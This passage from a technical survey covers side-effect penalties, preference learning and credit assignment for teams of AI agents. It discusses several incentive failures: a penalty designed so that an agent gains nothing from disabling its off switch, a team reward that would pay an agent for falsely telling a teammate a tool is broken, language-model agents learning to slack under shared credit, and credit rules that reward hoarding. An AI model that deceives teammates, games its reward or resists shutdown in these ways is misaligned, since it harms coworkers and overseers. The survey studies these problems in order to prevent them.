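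Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it does not try to maximise. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to do well on them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that an agent doesn't benefit from disabling its off switch. The designers don't have to guess what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, and in their tests as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect.

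These methods can protect other people even when the agent's objective doesn't refer to them. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, a person paced back and forth between the agent and its goal. An ordinary learner walked into the person, while the agent with the penalty went around. In the simulation, bumping into the person removed them from the world, which changed how well the agent could achieve its random goals.

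The protection fails when harming someone leaves the agent's own options intact. Once A is holding the shared tool, doing nothing means continuing to hold it, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize A for keeping it. Returning the tool might well be penalized, because B could take it and A could then no longer do the jobs that need it. The penalty, which is meant to make A cautious, would then give A a reason to keep the tool even when it isn't using it.

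Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticise earlier methods for considering only the agent's own future abilities. One of these methods, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. Penalising empowerment, the agent's control over what happens next, has a related weakness. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts power to a million homes adds only one bit of control, because the agent can either press it or not.

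The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces more of something harmless. They also warn that in a world where small actions have large consequences, a strong penalty can stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one fails to prevent real harm. This problem is more likely with teammates, because they react to so much of what an agent does.

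Later work has made the strength of the penalty easier to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This method still requires someone to decide which outcomes are undesirable and for whom.

### Harm that agents cause only together

Even a reward that included harm to others would have to account for joint side effects, such as the blocked corridor in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's warehouse. Suppose people can get past one large shelf but not two, and robots A and B each bring one into the corridor. A recording of robot A alone would show it carrying a shelf along a permitted route, as it does every day.

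The designer could penalize robots for taking large shelves through the corridor, but a robot that is alone there would then take a detour that helps nobody. It would be better to penalize a robot only when another is already inside, but the score for entering then depends on what the other robot is doing, and two robots that arrive together may both wait.

It is also unclear which robot to blame. With two shelves in the corridor, removing either would unblock it, so each robot seems responsible for the whole blockage. With three, removing any one leaves it blocked, so no robot seems responsible. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an open question, because people can report that a group of agents has caused harm, but the report does not show whose behaviour should change. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, one of the ways of assigning credit and blame, divides a joint penalty among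 the robots.

One advantage of teams, which Saisubramanian and colleagues also mention, is that an agent may be able to reverse a side effect that its teammate cannot.

### Helping, persuading, pressuring and deceiving

Suppose that B stops using the shared tool and picks up the hand tool because of something A did. The same change in B's behaviour could have come about in several ways:

| Kind of influence | What A does | What changes for B |
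|---|---|---|
| Helping | Sharpens the hand tool | B has a better option than before |
| Persuading | Tells B, truthfully, that the hand tool suits today's job | B knows more and has the same options |
| Pressuring | Threatens to block B's path if it uses the shared tool | Refusing becomes more costly |
| Deceiving | Tells B that the shared tool is broken when it works | B has a false belief |

A reward for getting B to switch would be the same in all four cases, as would a penalty for changing B's behaviour. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs to know what B believed, what choices it had and what it was trying to do. B's score helps only if it reflects B's aims. If B is a person who wants practice with the hand tool, a drop in output may be welcome.

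An agent can also mislead someone without sending a message. Klassen and colleagues call an unplanned change in what others know or believe an epistemic side effect. In another of their kitchen tests, a sign warned people that the floor was wet. A robot that considered only its own task knocked the sign over as it passed, and the next person assumed the floor was dry, slipped and lost 10 points.

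Banning false beliefs would not be enough. In a further test, the robot left a cupboard open and the person saw food inside. They were right that the cupboard contained food, but it had expired, and they ate it and became ill. False beliefs are also sometimes harmless or even lead to a better result.

Klassen and colleagues trained a robot to consider how well the person would do afterwards, given what the person had been able to see. The robot walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. But the researchers had written the person's possible policies by hand, and working them out in real life is much harder. The method also has no direct way to penalise a false belief, so it doesn't penalise a lie that leaves the listener no worse off.

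### Is a team reward enough?

A cooperative team arguably needs none of this. If the agents have one goal and the reward measures it properly, the team total already includes every effect on a teammate that matters to the team. A only has to learn that the total is highest when it returns the tool. It needs no baseline, because subtracting the same number from every total leaves their order unchanged. If B's policy changes, the totals change too, and A can learn from the new ones.

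A team reward also separates useful influence from other kinds. An agent can strongly affect its teammates while lowering the team's return, so *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for cooperative agents, encourages effects on teammates only when they accompany better results on the task. In the experiment with the factory key, a team reward would have favoured returning the key, which raised the combined score from −147 to −58.

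This argument is convincing about what software agents should aim for when they have no interests apart from their shared task. It is weaker when a total leaves out something people care about. In the key experiment, the first agent could use the key and then return it, or wait while the second agent went first. The combined score was −58 either way, so a team reward doesn't depend on who waits. The difference might not matter between two programs, but it would matter to a person who always had to go second.

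A team reward can favour deception. If B keeps any tool it gets, the team scores 1 point more when B uses the hand tool. A could gain that point for the team by falsely telling B that the shared tool is broken, and people who judge only the team's output would reward the lie.

The team's total reward doesn't include effects on bystanders. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots can finish all their deliveries while blocking the corridor, so a reward for deliveries is no lower when workers cannot get through. The designer could count those workers as members of the team, but would then have to find out what they want and how much weight to give it.

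The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, because random variation in teammates' scores also changes the team's total. Suppose that each robot's score varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the others, and that keeping the tool lowers the team's total by 1 point. In a team of two, A would need about 144 shifts of keeping the tool and 144 of returning it before the difference in the average total was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. In a team of twenty, it would need about 1,440 of each, and its teammates would have to keep the same policies throughout.

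## Learning a team's rewards from human preferences

In a simulation, the designer can compute a team reward that includes B's losses by adding up the robots' scores. When no formula can score the work, people have to compare recordings of it, and the reward then depends on what the recordings show and whose work the evaluators judge.

### One verdict for the team or one for each agent

If B switches to the hand tool whenever A keeps the shared one, an evaluator who sees only A's work still prefers that A keep it with probability 0.88, while an evaluator who sees the whole team prefers this with probability 0.27. A reward model trained on the first evaluator's choices would score keeping the tool 2 points above returning it, while one trained on the second's would score it 1 point below.

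Whole teams are hard to judge, even though showing people the whole team seems the obvious choice. Mu and colleagues give the example of online battle games, where an evaluator has to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once, and mistakes become more likely as the team grows. Some methods instead have people judge which of two agents in the same recording contributed more. This is easier, but it only makes sense if the two agents do similar jobs.

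Another option is to collect a separate judgment for each agent, with one evaluator judging how the shift went for A and another how it went for B. B's evaluator compares a score of 5 when A returned the tool with a score of 2 when A kept it, and prefers the first shift with probability 0.95. The two reward models then score keeping the tool at +2 for A and −3 for B. These scores sum to −1, which equals the change in the team total, although neither evaluator judged the team as a whole.

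This works only if both models use the same scale. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of a difference from how consistently people choose, so a careless evaluator makes differences look smaller. If B's evaluator preferred returning the tool only 82% of the time, the model would estimate B's loss at 1.5 points instead of 3. The sum would be +0.5, and A would learn to keep the tool. More comparisons from the same evaluator would not correct this error.

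### From verdicts to policies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to train a team using separate preference labels for each agent. Their learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot make new ones. Each example is a pair of recordings of the whole team, and each agent has a label saying which recording was better for that agent.

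A network predicts a reward for every agent at every step. The program fits these rewards to the labels as it would for a single agent, except that it adds up the penalties for all the agents.

The policies then train on the sum of the agents' predicted rewards. Zhang and colleagues used a value decomposition network, which treats the team's Q-value as a sum of separate Q-values:

Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

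Because the team value is the sum of the agents' Q-values, each agent can maximize it by choosing the action with its own highest Q-value. But a sum cannot represent an action whose value depends on what a teammate does at the same time. Suppose two robots can each enter a corridor or wait, and the team gets 0 points if both wait and 1 point if only one enters. A sum that matches those values must give 2 points when both enter, even if they block the corridor. Effects that arrive a step later are easier to represent. For example, when B finds the tool rack empty, the lower team return that follows can reduce the Q-value of A's earlier choice.

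### Why recordings of good teamwork are not enough

A single agent can learn a good policy from recordings that cover only the best policy, as long as it avoids whatever the recordings leave out. Zhang and colleagues proved that such recordings are not enough when several agents each have their own preferences.

They aim for a Nash equilibrium and measure the distance from one by the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

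They consider three levels of coverage. With single-policy coverage, the recordings give enough information about the equilibrium. With unilateral coverage, the recordings also show what happens when any one agent departs from the equilibrium while the others keep to it. With uniform coverage, the recordings give enough information about every joint policy.

The counterexample to single-policy coverage uses two one-step games. In each, the first player picks top or bottom and wants a high score, while the second picks left or right and wants a low score.

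| Choices | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Top, right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bottom, left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Bottom, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In game 1, the equilibrium is top-left. If the first player switched to bottom, the score would fall to 0, and if the second switched to right, it would rise to 1, so neither wants to switch. In game 2, the equilibrium is bottom-right for the same reason.

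The recordings contain only top-left and bottom-right, so they include the equilibrium of both games. But these two outcomes score 0.5 in both games, so an evaluator who compared them would choose at random. No number of such comparisons could reveal which game the players were playing.

The learner must therefore give the same answer for both games. If it answers top-left, it is right in game 1, but in game 2 each player could gain 0.5 by switching, so the Nash gap is 1. If both players toss a coin, the gap is 0.5 in each game. Whatever probabilities they use, the gaps in the two games add up to 1, so the learner's answer has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of them. A few comparisons between top-left and top-right, where only the second player has switched, would show which game it is.

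Zhang and colleagues also proved that unilateral coverage is enough. Their algorithm estimates the Nash gap of every joint policy and errs on the high side. For each agent, it takes the highest return the agent could plausibly get by deviating and subtracts the lowest return the agent could plausibly get by staying. Where data are scarce, these two estimates are far apart, so the estimated gap is large. At an equilibrium with unilateral coverage, both are accurate, so the estimated gap is small. The algorithm picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. The true gap is very unlikely to be larger than the estimate, so it is very likely small too.

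Unilateral coverage needs far less data than uniform coverage. Three agents with four actions each have 4³ = 64 joint actions in a one-step game. One of these is the equilibrium, and each agent can depart from it in three ways, so the recordings need to cover only 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 joint actions. With ten such agents, the recordings need to cover only 31 of more than a million joint actions. However, whoever collects the data has to know roughly where the equilibrium is before recording departures from it.

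If both robots in the workshop receive the team total, returning and sharing the tool is an equilibrium with a total of 7, because the total falls to 6 if only A deviates and to 5 if only B does. Recordings of these good shifts never show an empty rack, so they give no information about what happens to B when A keeps the tool. Unilateral coverage requires recordings in which A keeps the tool and B follows its usual policy. If that policy is to pick up the hand tool when the rack is empty, the recordings include this response, so they capture both the direct and behavioural effects of A's action. But they don't include the hoarding that B might learn after many shifts with an empty rack, because B's policy would have changed too.

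The theorem matters less for a team that shares one reward. A designer can treat such a team as a single learner that chooses joint actions, so recordings of the best joint policy are enough in principle. The two players in the counterexample, by contrast, want opposite things. Better coverage does not help if evaluators judge A only by its own output.

### Smoother rewards and caution about unfamiliar actions

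The algorithm in the proof is too slow for practical use, so Zhang and colleagues built a simpler one with two additions.

The first deals with timing. Each label applies to a whole recording and gives no information about which step made it better. Rewards of 2, 2 and 2 over three steps have the same total as 0, 0 and 6, so they fit the labels equally well. The network tended to learn the second kind, which is harder for a policy to learn from. It can also find shortcuts. Expert teams often begin in the same way, for instance, so a network could learn to recognise their opening moves without learning what makes them good. To discourage both problems, Zhang and colleagues penalise sudden changes in reward:

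loss = penalty for wrong predictions + (α / variance of the rewards) × Σₕ (rₕ − rₕ₊₁)²

Here rₕ is the reward at step h, and α sets the smoothing strength. The squared changes add up to 0 for the even rewards and 36 for the uneven ones. Dividing by the variance keeps the smoothing equally strong when all the rewards are scaled by the same factor.

The second addition is pessimism about actions that the recordings rarely contain. The reward model has little basis for scoring these actions and may score them much too high. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to imitate the agents in the recordings, which gives the probability π_b(s, a) that those agents would take the joint action a in state s. The policies then train on

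predicted reward + β × log π_b(s, a)

where the program first standardises the predicted rewards and never lets the second term fall below −10. With β = 1, an action that the recorded agents take half the time loses about 0.7 points, and one that they take 1% of the time loses 4.6.

This protects the team against errors in the reward model, but it doesn't necessarily protect teammates from harm. If the robots in the recordings usually keep their tools, A receives a small penalty for keeping a tool and a large one for returning it.

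### Tests with simulated evaluators

Zhang and colleagues used a program instead of people to give feedback in their experiments. The program produced labels from the true scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulated evaluators took account of everything the scores measured.

There were four tasks. In Spread, agents cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other knows. In Tag, a group chases a faster agent whose policy is fixed. In Overcooked, two agents fetch ingredients, cook them and serve the dishes.

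Zhang and colleagues recorded expert teams, half-trained "rookie" teams, teams that acted at random, and mixed teams in which one rookie joined the experts. The mixed teams provide the examples of unilateral departures. The table shows average scores for two of the tasks, and higher is better in both.

| Recordings | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −29.0 | 3 |
| ¾ experts, ¼ random | −18.8 | 35 |
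| ½ experts, ¼ mixed teams, ¼ random | −18.8 | 222 |
| Equal shares of all four kinds | −18.9 | 239 |

In Reference and Overcooked, recordings of experts alone gave the worst results, probably because comparing one good performance with another gives the reward model little to learn from. Adding random play was enough to fix this in Reference, while in Overcooked most of the improvement came from adding the mixed teams. The choice of recordings hardly mattered in Spread, and in Tag the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

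The rise from 35 to 222 in Overcooked fits the theory, but it could also have come from the recordings of middling quality that the mixed teams added, which the set of experts and random teams lacked. Zhang and colleagues did not test a set with experts, random teams and full teams of rookies, which would have separated the two explanations. All four tasks were also cooperative in practice, unlike the game in the counterexample, and the researchers measured the team's score without checking whether any agent could gain by deviating.

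Pessimism had a much larger effect than smoothing. Without pessimism, the Overcooked team scored 0, compared with 239 at β = 10. Turning off smoothing lowered scores in Spread and Reference but not in the other two tasks.

The learned rewards could be wrong in detail even when the team did well. In Overcooked, the predicted reward at each step had almost no correlation with the true one, although the team trained on it scored 239. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may reward cooking a dish when the true reward comes from serving it. Since the team has to do both, the total rewards are similar, but it would be unwise to use such a model to judge which action or agent helped or harmed the team. Some of the success may also come from imitation, because pessimism pulls the policies towards the recorded behaviour. The experiments did not include a team trained by imitation alone for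 comparison.

The method also worked less well in larger teams. With seven agents in Spread, the trained teams did worse than agents that moved at random.

### Comments, team verdicts and separate evaluators

Later methods differ mainly in the feedback they use. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns people's comments into rewards for particular agents. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) learns policies from comparisons of whole teams without fitting a separate reward model. Mu and colleagues give each agent its own evaluator.

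| Method | Feedback | What it learns first | Source of feedback in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons, one label per agent | A reward for each agent | Simulated from true scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Comments on videos of the team | Extra rewards for each agent | People |
| Bui and colleagues | Comparisons, one label per team | The team's Q-values | Fixed rules or GPT-4o |
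| Mu and colleagues | Comparisons, one evaluator per agent | A reward for each agent | Hand-written rules |

In M3HF, training pauses up to five times so a person can watch videos of the team and comment on them. A language model, GPT-4o, identifies which agent each comment concerns and turns the comment into a reward by filling in a template. For example, "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes a reward that rises as the red chef gets closer to the onion. Other templates reward an action or the state of an object. M3HF adds the new reward to the agent's existing ones, then raises its weight if the score on the original task improves and lowers it otherwise.

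Wang and colleagues tested this in a version of Overcooked where three agents prepare a salad and each sees only the area around it. In a kitchen with a partition down the middle, a standard learner scored 27 after 1,000 rounds of training. The best of three hand-written extra rewards raised this to 95, while M3HF reached 165 after 400 rounds. In a separate comparison in the same paper, M3HF scored 103 on this task, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. In that comparison, the score fell to 69 when the weights were not adjusted, and to 43 when people commented only at the start. The paper does not report how many people commented or how experienced they were.

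They also simulated poor feedback. In their example, the comment praised the agents for finishing two salads when they had not, and added that there was nothing to improve. The team did only slightly worse than the standard learner, but this is a fairly easy test because the comment was useless rather than harmful. Comments from a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, were too vague to help much, though current models may well do better.

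Comments can convey effects on teammates more directly than comparisons can. Somebody who tells the green chef to stop blocking the cutting board identifies both the problem and the agent causing it. But the weighting rule can cancel this advantage, because a comment loses weight if following it lowers the original task score. If that score counted only robot A's output, following a comment that told A to return the tool would lower the score from 4 to 2, and the comment would lose weight. Wang and colleagues' agents share a team score, so advice that helps a teammate can raise it. Advice that protects a bystander at the team's expense would still lose weight.

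O-MAPL uses the rewards implied by a team's Q-values. The reward for a step equals the Q-value of the action taken minus the discounted value of the next state, so a Q-value of 10 followed by a discounted value of 8 implies a reward of 2. The program adjusts the team's Q-values until the implied rewards match the evaluators' choices. Each agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that were good for the team. At a typical setting, an action with a Q-value 1 point above the value of the state gets a weight of 2.7, and an action 1 point below gets 0.37. Agent A could therefore learn to return the tool because this raised the team's value, even though A got less done. But each label covers the whole team, so the program needs many varied comparisons to identify which agent's behaviour influenced the evaluators' choices.

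Bui and colleagues found no collection of human preferences for multi-agent tasks, so they made two sets of labels. For one, a simple rule marked the recording from the more skilled team as preferred. For the other, GPT-4o chose between recordings after reading descriptions of the game. They used 2,000 labelled pairs for each of 19 battles in the video game StarCraft II. With the rule's labels, O-MAPL had the highest or equal highest win rate in 17 battles. In one battle between teams of ten, it won 54% of games, compared with 41% for a method that fitted a reward model first. In another battle, agents that imitated the preferred recordings won 89%, close to O-MAPL's 93%. O-MAPL had a higher win rate with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's in 18 of the 19 battles, but the experiment does not show whether people would have agreed with either set.

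Mu and colleagues proved that adding up reward models from separate evaluators can lead to a Nash equilibrium for the true team objective. The proof assumes that an agent's evaluator prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's return, and that when a change benefits one agent, the others together lose less than that agent gains. These assumptions exclude cases like the shared tool. If A's evaluator looks only at A's output, keeping the tool violates both, because A gains 2 points and B loses 3. The proof also puts all the reward models on a common scale, which a careless evaluator would disrupt.

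Their training program penalizes conflicts between an agent's evaluator and the estimated team total, but here the penalty would push the estimate in the wrong direction. A's evaluator scores keeping the tool higher than returning it, while the total is 1 point higher when A returns it. The program can reduce the penalty by raising the estimated total for keeping the tool until the two no longer conflict. Mu and colleagues give the penalty a small weight, so it might not change A's behaviour by itself.

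Mu and colleagues used hand-written rules in place of evaluators in their experiments. On three tasks, including Spread and Reference, the teams did about as well as teams trained on the true reward, though slightly worse in Spread. They also did as well as teams trained on the true reward on a simulated phone production line, where a stage that works too fast can leave the next one with more phones than it can hold. The rules covered some effects on teammates, such as collisions in Spread, so whoever wrote them had thought of those effects in advance. Mu and colleagues did not compare separate evaluators with one evaluator for the whole team, so it is unclear which works better.

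### When some of the feedback is wrong

Evaluators make mistakes, and some may try to mislead the learner. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* considers an attacker who can inspect all the data and change a fraction ε of it, including recordings and labels. The proposed algorithms first estimate each agent's reward with a method that limits the influence of altered examples. They then search for a joint policy with a small Nash gap, accounting for the remaining uncertainty.

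With uniform coverage, the part of the error that comes from the attack grows almost in proportion to ε, while with unilateral coverage it grows with √ε. Reducing the altered share from 4% to 1% would therefore cut that part of the guaranteed error to about a quarter with uniform coverage, but only to half with unilateral coverage. Under these guarantees, less varied data make a team more vulnerable to bad feedback. It is an open question whether a better algorithm could improve the guarantee for unilateral coverage.

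Finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computing, so the paper also offers a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, and none can expect to gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The results are entirely theoretical, with experiments left to future work.

The guarantees apply when most of the feedback is sound, but an effect that evaluators cannot see can distort nearly all their choices in the same way. If most of A's evaluators saw only A's work and a few also saw B waiting for the tool, labels from those few who objected to A keeping it would look like errors. A method that discounts unusual labels could then discard the only feedback that took B into account.

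## Dividing a team's result into individual credit and blame

Suppose a reward model has learned to score the whole team correctly, giving 7 when robot A returns the shared tool and 6 when A keeps it and B switches to the hand tool. The training program still has to turn these scores into a training signal for each robot. It could give both robots the team's score, but this makes learning slow and can reward a robot that contributes nothing.

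### When everyone gets the same score

A shared score also changes with teammates' luck, so a robot in the earlier team of twenty needed to try each behaviour for about 1,440 shifts to detect an effect of 1 point. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that in teams whose members act in a fixed order, the variance of the shared signal grows in proportion to team size.

Shared scores can also lead to free-riding. People free-ride when work is a burden and they get the same reward without doing it. An AI agent whose only reward is the team's score gains nothing by slacking. It can still learn to slack, because training reinforces whatever it did when the team succeeded, even if it did nothing useful.

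Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found such "lazy agents" in pairs of language models that solved mathematics problems together. One model planned the solution and the other carried out the steps. They took turns until they reached an answer, and every turn received the same credit, based only on that answer. As training went on, the second model often sent a blank message or repeated what the planner had written. The researchers measured each message's influence by hiding it from the models and checking how much this changed their predictions of the next message. The second model's influence fell almost to zero.

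On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair got 75.0% right before training and 74.4% afterwards. Telling the models not to give trivial replies raised this only to 75.6%.

The researchers traced the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns to stop long conversations from dominating training. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the short one gets three times as much reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent were shorter early in training, so they benefited. The researchers also say the formula penalizes short conversations less when the answer is wrong, but this does not follow from their theorem, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty for each turn larger. The bias towards short conversations should therefore come from the successful ones.

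To fix the problem, they removed the division and added a reward for influencing the next message, averaged over similar messages from different runs. They also let the second model discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it if doing so made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

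| Set-up | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, same credit for every turn | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, with the changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With shared credit, two agents did worse than one. The influence reward seems to have mattered most. On one set of olympiad problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.3% without the influence reward, 47.9% with the division restored, and 50.6% without the option to start again. However, a message can influence a teammate without helping it, so the method still relies on the score for the final answer to favour useful messages.

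### The team's score without one agent

A more direct approach compares the team's score with the score it would have had without the agent. This is the difference reward:

D = G(all) − G(without agent i)

In *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023), an agent's credit, D, is the team's score, G, minus the score the team would have had without that agent. D is positive if the agent improved the result, negative if it made the result worse, and close to zero if it contributed little. Other versions replace the agent's action with a fixed default action instead of removing the agent.

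The subtraction can remove much of the noise. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early work on the idea, describes a problem in which 168 agents each choose a night to attend. A single agent would struggle to learn from the group's total, but subtracting what the total would have been without that agent leaves mostly its own effect. In the team of twenty robots, A would need about 72 shifts of each behaviour instead of 1,440. This assumes that the calculation keeps the teammates' luck from the actual shift, so that it cancels out. Simulating a new shift without A would add noise because the teammates' luck would be different.

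In the workshop, the result also depends on what B does when the program removes A. If A returns the tool, B uses it and scores 5, so D is 7 − 5 = 2. If A keeps the tool, B switches to the hand tool and the team scores 6. If the program then removes A, B scores 2 if it keeps working with the hand tool, or 5 if the program lets it re-plan and use the shared tool.

| What A does | D if B's actions stay fixed | D if B can re-plan |
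|---|---|---|
| Returns the tool | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Keeps the tool | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

If agent A's credit is calculated with agent B's actions held fixed, A gets more credit for keeping the tool, even though the team scores less. B is left with a worse tool and scores low, which makes A's contribution look larger. Letting B re-plan in the calculation corrects this.

The first column is consistent with the standard guarantee that an agent cannot raise its difference reward by lowering the team's score, because that guarantee holds only while the other agents' actions stay the same. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes the best outcome for each agent "given the other agents' behavior", and Deshmukh and colleagues also define the guarantee with teammates' actions fixed. When those actions are fixed, the subtracted score is the same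 whatever the agent does, so D ranks the agent's actions in the same order as G.

| B's fixed plan | A returns the tool | A keeps the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use the shared tool | G = 7, D = 2 | G = 3, D = −2 |
| Use the hand tool | G = 4, D = 2 | G = 6, D = 4 |

In each row, the action with the higher total also has the higher D. But when A keeps the tool, B changes its plan and the team moves from the top row to the bottom one. So A compares a D of 2 in the top row with a D of 4 in the bottom row, and the guarantee does not cover that comparison.

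Even when the guarantee applies, it protects only the total. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* notes that it does not limit how one agent's change affects the other agents' own rewards. If A gained 4 points from keeping the tool and B lost 3 as a result, the difference reward would still favour keeping it.

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid the problem with B's response by subtracting a score that depends only on what happened before the agent acted. That score is the team's average from that point on, across the agent's possible actions and its teammates' responses to each. If A keeps the tool half the time, the average is 6.5, so A's credit is +0.5 for returning the tool and −0.5 for keeping it.

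Their program estimates this credit without running the task again. It fits a model in which the team's score is a sum of contributions, one for each agent's action, then samples how later agents would respond to each choice and adds up the predicted contributions. This also divides an agent's credit into a part for its own action and a part for its effect on later agents, but the division can be unreliable. If B switches every time A keeps the tool, it's impossible to tell from the data which robot's action lowered the score, although the two parts still add up to the right credit. The basic model also can't represent actions whose value depends on one another, so the researchers tested a version with extra terms for pairs of actions.

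On Python coding problems, language-model teams trained with this method had 61% lower regret (a measure of the reward lost during training) than teams with shared credit. On science questions, their regret was 17% lower than with the best comparable method.

### Shapley values

Difference rewards can also divide blame badly. As in the earlier corridor example, they blame each of two robots for the whole blockage, but none of three. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by averaging. Suppose the agents join the team one at a time, and each gets the change in the score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average over every possible order of joining:

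φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [G(S and i) − G(S)]

The sum covers every group S that does not contain agent i, |S| is the size of the group, and n is the number of agents. In the corridor, the second robot to arrive causes the blockage. With two robots, each arrives second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the blame. With three, each gets a third. The shares always add up to the whole. But an exact calculation needs the score of every possible group, and a team of twenty has more than a million groups.

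A fair share is not necessarily a good training reward. Working alone, A scores 4 if it keeps the tool and 2 if it returns it, while B scores 5. If A keeps the tool, it adds 4 points when it joins first and 6 − 5 = 1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. If A returns the tool, it adds 2 points in either order, so its Shapley value is 2. A would therefore learn to keep the tool, even though B can re-plan in this calculation. Keeping the tool lowers B's score by 3 points, but the Shapley value splits that loss equally between the robots, so A gains 2 points and loses only 1.5.

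In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measured how much better a team could have done if some or all of its members had acted optimally, and compared several ways of dividing this shortfall among the agents as blame. They found that with the Shapley value, an agent's blame can rise when it changes its behaviour in a way that improves the team's result.

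For example, suppose B always uses the hand tool out of habit, and keeping the shared tool gains A only half a point. When A keeps the tool, the team's total rises from 4 to 4.5, but A's blame also rises, from 0.25 to 1.25, because the team then can't reach 7 even if B changes its habit. It may be reasonable to blame A for that, but a robot that learned from this blame would give up the shared tool and leave the team with the lower total.

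The Banzhaf index instead gives every group the same weight. It would blame each of three robots in the corridor for half the blockage, so the total blame would be one and a half times the actual harm. Another rule blames an agent only for the improvement it could have made alone. It never blames an agent more for doing better, but it would blame none of the three robots. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both over-blaming and the wrong incentive, but it leaves some of the shortfall unassigned.

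### Re-running a conversation

A team of language models can often repeat part of a conversation, while a robot team can't easily restart a shift. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works on training teams of language models and related subjects, and only one explicitly measured a message's value by comparing it with alternatives.

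*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes that method, which requires a record of everything the agents read. The program returns to a chosen point in the record, replaces one message, and lets the rest of the team continue to the end. It does this for several alternative messages, usually more than once each. A message's credit is its average score minus the average for the alternatives. In the shared-tool example, returning the tool would get a credit of 7 − 6 = +1, and keeping it would get 6 − 7 = −1.

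The record before the message and the policies of the agents that act later stay fixed. Those agents' actions can still change, so the credit includes effects on their behaviour. But it leaves out what teammates might learn afterwards, such as B's hoarding.

Chen and colleagues tested how accurate the credit was in a two-agent team solving mathematics problems. They ranked four alternative messages by continuing from each to the end four times, then compared this ranking with one based on 16 new runs per message. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16 runs. A network trained to predict the messages' values reached only 0.29.

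Teams trained with this credit scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with shared credit. In that experiment, each message could contain at most 512 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. When the limit was 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%. Training with this credit raised the score only to 89.5%, and shared credit raised it to 89.0% before training broke down. The large gain in the first experiment may therefore partly reflect teams learning to finish within the limit.

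Re-running takes fewer messages when several solutions share a plan. Writing two plans and four solutions to each takes 10 messages, while eight separate conversations, each with one plan and one solution, take 16. In the experiment with longer messages, training with re-runs used 37% fewer tokens than a method that trained a network to predict values.

Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restated the problem, so its alternative messages differed little in value. A longer chain also spreads a fixed number of runs over more messages.

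The method loses its guarantee if something outside the record affects what happens next, such as a change to a database that the program cannot undo. It also needs a score for every re-run. A program could check the answers to these mathematics problems, but for other work, people or a reward model would have to score many more runs.

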